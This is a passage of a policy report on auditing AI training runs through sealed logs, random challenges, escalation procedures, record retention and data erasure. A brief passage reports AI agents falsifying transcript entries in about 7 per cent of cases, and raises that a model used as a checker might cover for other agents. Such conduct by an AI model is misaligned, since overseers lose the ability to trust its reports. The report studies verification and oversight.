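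The treaty also lets the inspected state protect its secrets. Under a procedure called managed access, the state can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. Afterwards, the council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and can ask it to pay some of the cost.

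All of this could work for training logs, but no state is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, it invites retaliation, and an inspection that finds nothing may clear a guilty state. If an AI treaty relied on accusations, its challenges might also go unused. Most openings should therefore come from routine random draws, which involve no accusation, with challenges by other states held in reserve.

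A delay before inspection is less of a problem for sealed logs than for chemical plants. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the disputed area, which gives it time to remove evidence. A developer given the same delay could destroy a committed log, but couldn't replace it with an innocent one.

It would also be hard to decide how much evidence a state needs before it can make a request. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and intelligence can reveal the broad shape of another state's computing and power infrastructure, but rarely what the computers are doing. A state might therefore have good reason to suspect a data centre without being able to name a run. Almost no request would qualify if the treaty demanded proof about a particular run, but states could use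 requests to spy on each other if it demanded none. The convention's weak filter beforehand and review for abuse afterwards seem the better choice. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computations can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

The second precedent uses commitments directly. In 2019, Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a "cryptographic escrow" for nuclear disarmament, with North Korea as their main example. A state may not want to hand over a list of all its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, because the list could also serve as a list of targets. In their scheme, the state

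1. writes a complete declaration of its sites and assets at the outset
2. publishes a cryptographic commitment to the whole declaration
3. reveals the entries in stages as negotiations progress
4. admits inspectors to check each entry after revealing it.

The state can keep the list secret until the other side makes its own concessions, but can't change the list as it learns what interests inspectors. If satellite images reveal a site missing from the committed declaration, the state has been caught lying.

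A developer could do the same with its training runs. At the end of each quarter, it would commit to a numbered list of every run above a certain size, with the chips and dates for each, and then open the entries one by one. If evidence later showed that 2,000 chips had been training for a week in August, the developer would have to point to the matching entry. If there wasn't one, the list would be incomplete. The main difficulty is that training runs are much easier to hide from satellites than nuclear facilities are, so the auditor would need chip inspections or power readings to test whether the list was complete.

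### Four ways to fail a challenge

Cankaya distinguishes three events that would end a check early. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer has failed the challenge outright. A replay that gives a different result calls for an investigation, and so does a disagreement between the checkers. Splitting the first event in two would help, because a lost record and an altered one have different causes.

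| Outcome | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | Easiest next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | A failed disk | The developer destroyed the record or never had one | See whether the developer reported the loss before the draw |
| Record doesn't match its hash | A flipped bit, a lost salt or the wrong file | The developer substituted another record | Search for a small error that explains the mismatch |
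| Replay doesn't match | A faulty chip or a missing software setting | The data, settings or weights in the record are false | Repeat the replay on the original type of chip |
| Checkers disagree | A bug or hardware fault in one cluster | One party is sabotaging the check or leaking data | Run the check again and count the fault |

If a developer says it has lost a record, the date of the report helps show whether the loss was accidental. A developer that reports a loss in March couldn't have known that the auditor would draw that record in June. If it reports the loss only after the draw, the excuse is much weaker. The rules could require developers to report losses within a few days and count any later report as a failure. A dishonest developer might still report the loss of its worst records early, so the rules would also need a limit on total losses.

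A hash mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was fraud or a single flipped bit. The developer can make it possible to tell by dividing each checkpoint into small pieces and committing to them in a Merkle tree. The 1,863 GiB Olmo checkpoint, for example, would make about 1.9 million one-mebibyte pieces, and their hashes would take up only 61 megabytes. If a single piece fails to match, the developer can flip each of its 8.4 million bits in turn and hash the result, which would take at most about two and a half hours at one gigabyte per second. If one result matches the published hash, the developer has recovered the original and proved that a flipped bit was the cause. A developer that had substituted a different file wouldn't find a match.

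In a **replay mismatch**, the developer has produced the right record, but rerunning the training doesn't reproduce the recorded result. The binary search described earlier can find the first step that differs, and investigators can then check the job logs for a hardware failure at that moment. Cankaya adds that the developer may have supplied the wrong details for rerunning the calculation, in which case corrected details should produce a match.

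**Disagreement between checkers.** Three clusters in an evaluation room might return two passes and one fail. Cankaya's requirement that all three agree, described earlier, prevents the developer's cluster and the third party's from outvoting an honest auditor, as they could under a majority vote.

The checkers also need to be independent of the system they check. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the team didn't notice for some time. The team saw no sign that the model was lying, but couldn't rule out that it was covering for other agents.

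### Why it is hard to assign blame

The developer usually knows more than the auditor about what caused a mismatch, because it runs the machines, keeps the maintenance records and employs the engineers. It can make a violation look like an accident by waiting for a real hardware failure and hiding the violation in the same segment.

An AI agent could also be responsible for a false record. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests. A developer could therefore hand over a false record in good faith. The auditor may still hold the developer responsible because it chose the safeguards, but careless supervision calls for a different remedy from fraud.

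False alarms can be dangerous between states. Cankaya cites the intelligence failures over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. He does not specify how the agreed procedure for attributing failures would work.

### An escalation ladder

One possible procedure starts with the steps that expose the fewest secrets. Each step has a deadline, and the auditor moves to the next only if the failure remains unexplained.

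1. Repeat the check. The same records go through the same test on different machines, so the auditor learns nothing new about the developer.
2. Ask for an explanation. The developer supplies maintenance logs, loss reports or a corrected file, and the auditor tests whether they account for the failure.
3. Draw more records. The auditor opens a larger random sample from the same run to find out whether the failure was isolated.
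4. Investigate in person. Inspectors interview staff and examine machines at the site under managed access.
5. Reach a finding. A third party that both sides accepted in advance decides between error, negligence and deliberate violation, and the agreed penalty follows.

The third step can distinguish hardware faults from cheating. Suppose that honest hardware faults cause one segment in a thousand to fail, while a cheating developer has falsified 1 per cent of its segments. If the auditor draws another 1,000 segments and continues only if at least five fail, it will clear more than 99 per cent of honest developers and still catch about 97 per cent of cheating ones.

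This takes a lot of computation. At the earlier estimate of about 30 hours to replay one segment of a large run on a single rack, 1,000 segments would take more than three years. If the segments were a tenth as long, they would take about four months, which is slow for a regulator and probably too slow for a treaty dispute. A larger evaluation room would shorten the wait but would cost more and be harder to guard.

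An auditor could also abuse the ladder by programming its own cluster to fail to try to get a larger sample. The third step should therefore require all three clusters to confirm the failure.

Some failures will stay unexplained under any procedure. The parties could agree to tolerate a small number each year and treat anything above it as a violation. This would give both sides a reason to maintain their equipment, but a careful cheat could pass off a few deliberate violations as unexplained failures every year.

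### Does a refusal prove guilt?

One argument for treating a refusal as guilt is that a guilty developer will refuse every time if refusing harms it less than opening an incriminating record. Cankaya's rule that a missing record fails the challenge outright removes that advantage. The developer also agreed to the scheme in advance, and an innocent developer loses little by opening its records if they stay in a sealed room on its own site.

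However, an innocent developer can have good reasons to refuse. It may suspect that the auditor is searching without a specific suspicion, or that information will leak from the inspection room. It may have promised customers that nobody else would read their data, or another country's law may forbid disclosure. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years, and many governments took this as a sign that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, however, the US-led search found no stockpiles.

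A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest developers rarely refuse. Suppose 5 per cent of developers cheat, and that 80 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest developers refuse a challenge. About 46 per cent of refusals would then come from cheats. If a more secure evaluation room made it safer to open records and so cut honest refusals to 1 per cent, that share would rise to about 81 per cent.

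Another objection is that many legal systems protect people, and to some extent companies, from having to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could make a company hand over existing documents, but couldn't make it give answers that amounted to admitting a violation. If courts apply the same principle to the AI Act, it shouldn't protect sealed logs, which exist before anyone asks for them, but it might protect the explanations requested at the second step of the ladder.

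The better rule is to punish refusal as a violation in itself, without treating it as proof of the suspected one. A developer that objects to a challenge could appeal to a neutral body within a few days and propose another way to settle the question, as under managed access. If it loses and still refuses, it has broken the agreement, and the auditor doesn't need to show that the hidden record was incriminating. But the penalty for refusing has to be at least as large as the penalty for the suspected violation, or a guilty developer would still be better off refusing.

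## How long must the sealed records be kept?

A developer has to keep its sealed records for as long as an auditor may challenge them. A hash is 32 bytes and can stay in a public log indefinitely, but nobody can rebuild a record from it. Once the developer deletes a record, the auditor has nothing to hash and compare with the published value.

After a developer deletes a record, a copy may survive elsewhere, for example with a former employee. An auditor can test that copy against the hash if the salt also survives. The salts for a million records fill only 32 megabytes, so the developer should normally keep them long after deleting the records.

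Challenges can come years after the training data was collected. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018, which the company later used as training data. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and in November 2026 the court had still not decided whether such training was legal, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Cankaya adds that long storage makes cheating harder. If auditors can recheck old records with newer software, a cheat has to guess in advance which tricks that software will miss.

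### What it costs to keep every checkpoint

A model with one trillion parameters has about 2 TB of weights when each is stored in two bytes. An auditor can run the model with these, but replaying its training requires the full-precision weights (four bytes each) and the two extra numbers the optimizer keeps for each weight (another eight bytes).

10^12 parameters × (4 + 8) bytes = 12 TB per checkpoint

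1,000 checkpoints × 12 TB = 12,000 TB = 12 PB

Saving 1,000 checkpoints in a 54-day run would mean saving one every 78 minutes. They would fill 400 hard drives of 30 TB each, before any backups. The 30-trillion-token dataset mentioned earlier would add 120 TB, or 1 per cent more.

In 2025, large cloud providers charged roughly 2 US cents per gigabyte per month for ordinary storage and 0.1 cent for their slowest archives, which can take a day or two to return a file. At those prices, 12 PB would cost about $2.9 million a year in ordinary storage or $144,000 in an archive. Ten years in the archive would cost about $1.4 million, or 1.4% of the cost of a $100 million training run. An audit can usually wait a day or two for a file, so a developer with that training budget couldn't plausibly cite storage costs as its reason for deleting checkpoints.

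### Ways to keep less

The table compares four ways to store 1,000 checkpoints over ten years. In the tiered plan, the developer keeps all of them for the first year, one in ten through year five, and one in a hundred through year ten.

| What the developer keeps | Ten years in a slow archive | Ten years in ordinary storage | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All full checkpoints | $1.4 million | $29 million | Nothing |
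| One full checkpoint in ten | $0.14 million | $2.9 million | Short replays |
| All weights, at two bytes each | $0.24 million | $4.8 million | Any replay |
| Tiered deletion | $0.21 million | $4.2 million | Short replays after the first year |

Keeping fewer checkpoints can raise the total cost because each replay takes longer. Suppose an auditor replays 300 segments, as in the earlier examples. If a $100 million run is divided into 1,000 segments, those replays would repeat 30 per cent of the training and cost about $30 million. With 10,000 segments, they would repeat 3 per cent and cost about $3 million. The larger archive would cost an extra $1.3 million a year, so one audit of that size would save more than the extra storage would cost over ten years.

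The developer could also keep a few checkpoints and recompute the rest when an auditor asks. For network traffic, Cankaya lets the developer either store the data behind the tap's hashes or reproduce it bit for bit. Reproducing it takes special networking software, because ordinary operating systems don't always divide the same data into the same packets, but it could save a lot of space. A fully used 100-gigabit-per-second link carries about a petabyte a day.

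Recomputing checkpoints is riskier because a file recomputed on a different type of chip may not match its hash, given the rounding differences described earlier. The developer would have to keep the original type of chip and software working for the whole retention period, or store rounding logs that could take more space than the missing checkpoints.

Tiered deletion also needs a rule for choosing what to delete. A developer free to choose would delete the incriminating checkpoints, and one that knew the schedule in advance could time a violation so that the first deletion removed the evidence. Selecting checkpoints by a public random draw at the time of each deletion would prevent both.

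### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (November 2026) keeps the least, because the researcher deletes most of the records while training is still going on. Its team, from Gonzaga University and Boise State University, designed it for scientists who check one another's work. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the researcher posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, model architecture, settings and procedure. The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, including the failures.
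2. A second scientist, the checker, trains a reference model from the same blueprint.
3. The researcher divides training into segments of 50 steps and publishes one Merkle root for each epoch, then keeps only the segments that a random draw selects, as described earlier.
4. The checker replays the saved segments and compares statistics from the whole run with those of the reference run.

The checker measures each replay by

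e = ‖replayed end − committed end‖ / ‖replayed end − start‖

The error e is the distance between the submitted and replayed weights at the end of the segment, divided by how far the weights moved during the replay. An honest segment gives a small e. If the researcher skipped the segment and submitted the starting weights as the final ones, e is exactly 1. The checker sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in replays of its own reference run.

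The team tested the method on 2,700 runs of three kinds of small model, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters each. Dishonest researchers flipped the signs of some gradients, corrupted some of the training data, or trained for part of the run and invented the rest. The checker replayed ten segments from each run. It rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted data, because these affected every segment. The results for invented training followed the sampling formula fairly closely:

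| Share of the run invented | Invented runs accepted | Most the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% | 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% |
| 50% | None | 0.1% |

The check wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs for an image classifier and none for the other two models. One partly invented segment also passed. The researcher had computed 35 of its 50 steps, so its error was 0.58, within that checker's tolerance of 0.65.

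Comparing statistics barely helped to detect invented runs, because the researchers had made them by copying genuine values and adding a little noise. Given one invented run and one honest run, the statistical detectors rated the invented one as more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

Deleting the segments that were not drawn cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17, from 2,312 MB to 140 MB for one model of about 300,000 parameters. Checking a run still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again. Most of that was the reference run, and the ten replays took under 1.5 seconds. A reference run would be too expensive for a frontier model, but its developer could still use the early draw to reduce storage. If a trillion-parameter run had 10,000 segments and the draw selected 300, the developer would keep a 12 TB starting checkpoint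 and 4 TB of final weights for each selected segment. That would take 4.8 PB instead of 120 PB, plus about 2.2 PB of working space if the developer published a root every day.

The team reports a weakness in drawing epoch by epoch. If the number of draws is fixed, a researcher who has seen the last one knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The last of ten random draws comes, on average, about 91 per cent of the way through, which leaves more than two of the 25 epochs after it. With 300 draws in a 54-day run, the period after the last draw would average about four hours, long enough for the afternoon of forbidden training in the earlier example.

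The team suggests drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that no one can predict future draws from past ones. At 3 per cent, a run of 10,000 segments would usually have between 265 and 335 draws. The team tested neither this method nor the early draw, because it chose all the segments at the start of each run and didn't build the ledger.

Early deletion also makes later tips much less useful. If a former employee reports a violation a year after training, the developer will have deleted 97 per cent of the segments. The auditor can still use the hashes to check that the segments join up and lead to the submitted model. The team left this check to a future version. Without it, a researcher could commit segments from one run and submit a model from another.

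### Proving that the records still exist

If an auditor first checks whether the developer still has its records when a challenge is made, the records may have been lost years before. In 2007, Juels and Kaliski proposed a way to check earlier, called a proof of retrievability. A customer encrypts a file, adds redundant data that can repair small losses, and hides random check blocks in it before sending it to a storage company. The customer later asks for a few of the check blocks. The company can't tell them from the rest of the file, so if it has deleted much of the file, it has probably lost some of them.

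A developer could use a similar method with a Merkle tree:

1. It encodes the archive so that any 90 per cent of the blocks are enough to rebuild it, which takes 11 per cent more space.
2. It publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all the encoded blocks.
3. Every month, the auditor asks for 100 random blocks, and the developer returns them with their sibling hashes.

If the developer had lost more than a tenth of the blocks, it would have less than a 1 in 38,000 chance of producing all 100. With one-mebibyte blocks, the auditor would receive about 100 megabytes a month from a 12 PB archive, plus roughly a kilobyte of hashes per block. The developer could encrypt the archive before encoding it, so the blocks would reveal nothing about the weights. Regular checks would also help date a loss, since an archive that passed in May and failed in June probably lost its data in between.

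The method handles large archives well, but Juels and Kaliski assume that an honest customer prepares the file. Here the developer both prepares and stores it, so the auditor needs evidence that the developer encoded the data correctly. Practical codes also work on small groups of blocks. A developer that knew the groups could delete every block of one incriminating checkpoint, and a check of 100 random blocks would almost certainly miss the gap. The checks therefore protect well against neglect or wholesale deletion, but offer little protection against the targeted removal of one record.

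In the memory challenges that Cankaya describes, the auditor times the answer to find out whether data is in a machine's fast memory, which responds in about 100 nanoseconds. A retention check needs no such deadline, because it doesn't matter where the developer stores the archive.

### Existing retention rules

None of the AI laws described earlier states how long a developer must keep its training checkpoints. The closest rules, with some from finance and network security, are these:

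| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of the system's operation | Six months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models from outside the EU | Technical documentation held by the developer's EU representative | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
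| US securities rule 17a-4 | Brokers' business records | Three or six years, depending on the record |
| EU financial rules (MiFID II) | Recordings of client orders | Five years, or seven if the regulator asks |
| US federal logging memo, until May 2026 | Full network traffic, at the highest logging level | 72 hours |

Kamimura says the AI Act's logging rules become enforceable on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Kamimura also lists tamper-evident storage as a requirement of Article 12, but Article 12 doesn't mention it. The documentation duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

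The logs required by the AI Act record what a system does after release, so they contain no evidence about its training. The Act's technical documentation describes the training, and an EU representative has to keep it for ten years. But the developer could delete the checkpoints and the record of the data order that would show whether the description is true.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep their safety protocols and detailed test results for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Lawmakers then rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely. That law requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it has no such rule for training logs.

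The rule "as long as the model is in use, plus five years" would also be sensible for sealed logs, because a model can cause harm, and give people reasons to sue, for as long as somebody runs it. The period should also cover later models that the developer builds from the same weights.

Securities rule 17a-4 also requires brokers either to store records on media that nobody can overwrite or to keep an audit trail of every change, which serves a similar purpose to a sealed log. Retention periods for raw traffic, such as the 72 hours in the old federal memo, are much shorter because the data takes up so much space. Storing 72 hours of traffic from one fully used link of 100 gigabits per second would take 3.2 PB. Cankaya notes that the US government replaced the memo with a rule that lets agencies set priorities according to risk.

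### Erasing personal data

Training data often contains personal information, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. Because entries in a transparency log can't be deleted, Kamimura suggests logging only hashes and keeping the data in a separate system that allows deletion. A sealed training log already works this way, but the hash stays public, so the developer needs to know whether the hash is personal data.

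EU data protection authorities generally treat a plain hash of an email address as personal data, because outsiders can test guesses against it. Whether a salted hash is personal data depends on who holds the salt. A developer with the record and its salt can connect the hash to a person, while an outsider who sees only the hash can't. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymized data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people concerned. Once the developer has destroyed both the record and the salt, nobody can connect the hash to a person, so it can probably stay public. France's data protection authority gave similar advice on blockchains in 2018. When a developer erases personal data, it therefore has to destroy the salt too, though it should keep its other salts.

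Removing one document from a petabyte archive is slow, and backups may still contain copies. The developer can instead encrypt each document with its own key, then destroy that key when the document must be deleted, which Kamimura calls crypto-shredding. For the 3.7 billion sequences in the earlier example, the keys would take about 118 GB. Destroying a key makes every backup of the document unreadable, though an auditor can't confirm that no copy of the key survives.

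Erasure also interferes with replay, because the auditor can't reproduce a training step exactly if one sequence is missing from its batch. Erasing 1,000 documents spread at random over a run of 10,000 segments would affect about 9.5 per cent of the segments. The auditor could replay a sample before the developer erased anything, but couldn't repeat those replays later.

The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure when the law requires it to keep the data, or when it needs the data for legal claims. A statutory retention period for training logs would therefore resolve much of the conflict between retention and erasure, but a developer in a voluntary scheme would have a weaker case for refusing. The developer should log the date of each erasure and the record's position, because it could otherwise invent requests to destroy evidence.

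Courts have protected privacy in other ways. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes an order in the copyright case requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT logs it had preserved. The judge thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but the court required all of it.

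### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

The same case includes a dispute over OpenAI's deletion of two training datasets, Books1 and Books2. OpenAI made them from the pirated books and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then deleted them in mid-2022, about a year before the first lawsuit. In March 2024, its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". OpenAI later withdrew that statement and argued that its reasons were confidential between lawyer and client.

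By contrast, *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection* (2025) alleges that the datasets were still in use when OpenAI deleted them, and that the company has never deleted any other training dataset. It also says there were many versions of the datasets, including separate ones for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the lawyers' messages confidential. Stein, the district judge, reversed that ruling in February 2026 because the statement about non-use had revealed no legal advice. He agreed with Wang that the authors hadn't shown enough to treat the deletion as unlawful destruction of evidence. OpenAI had recovered versions of both datasets and handed them over, but the authors say these are incomplete.

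A commitment could have settled that last point. If OpenAI had published a Merkle root over the books in each version when it trained the models, along with the number of books, anyone with the recovered files and salts could check how many matched. An auditor might find that 95 per cent of the original files had survived, and would know which positions were empty. If OpenAI still had the salts for the missing files, the authors could also test copies from the pirate library against the hashes, provided the copies were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. One commitment per version would also have made the number of versions clearer, although OpenAI could have left some versions out.

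The commitment wouldn't have shown why OpenAI deleted the data, which the two sides argued about for almost two years. It also wouldn't have settled whether the training was legal. Without records of the training itself, it couldn't have shown that a particular dataset went into a particular model. A retention duty would have helped more, because deleting the data early would have been a violation whatever the reason.

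Keeping such data also has legal risks. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), a court found that Anthropic could legally train on books it had lawfully acquired, but not download millions of pirated books and keep them in a general library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again* (2025) contrasts the Anthropic and OpenAI cases and sums them up as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't." A sealed archive usable only for audits is different from a working library, but a developer would want a law or court ruling confirming this before relying on it.

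### When hashes and logs grow old

Records that must last for decades may outlive the hash function that protects them. NIST published SHA-1 in 1995, and researchers produced the first real collision in 2017. NIST wants US agencies to stop using it by the end of 2030. SHA-256 dates from the early 2000s and has no known practical attack.

A collision attack in 2040 wouldn't let a developer replace a record that it committed to in 2026, because matching an existing digest is much harder than creating two records with the same digest. The danger is that a state might have secretly discovered the attack before the commitment and prepared two versions of the record with the same digest.

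Before the old hash function fails, the developer can hash the records again with a newer one and publish the new root. This works only while the developer still has the records. At the speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured when hashing Llama's files, rehashing 12 PB would take one machine about 117 days, or twelve machines about ten days.

Signatures may fail sooner, because a large quantum computer could forge the ones that most logs and witnesses use today. With a forged cosignature, a developer could backdate a new root. Kamimura advises designers of long-lived records to consider the quantum-resistant signatures that NIST standardised in August 2024, and to support several algorithms during the transition. For old entries, the developer can submit the signed roots to a log that already uses the newer signatures, which would prove that the old signatures existed before anyone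 could forge them.

Operators also close logs, as Valsorda did with his certificate log. The proofs a developer saves for each of its own entries take up only a few kilobytes, but they don't show whether the developer entered a second version of the same run. To check that, the auditor has to save the entire log before it closes.
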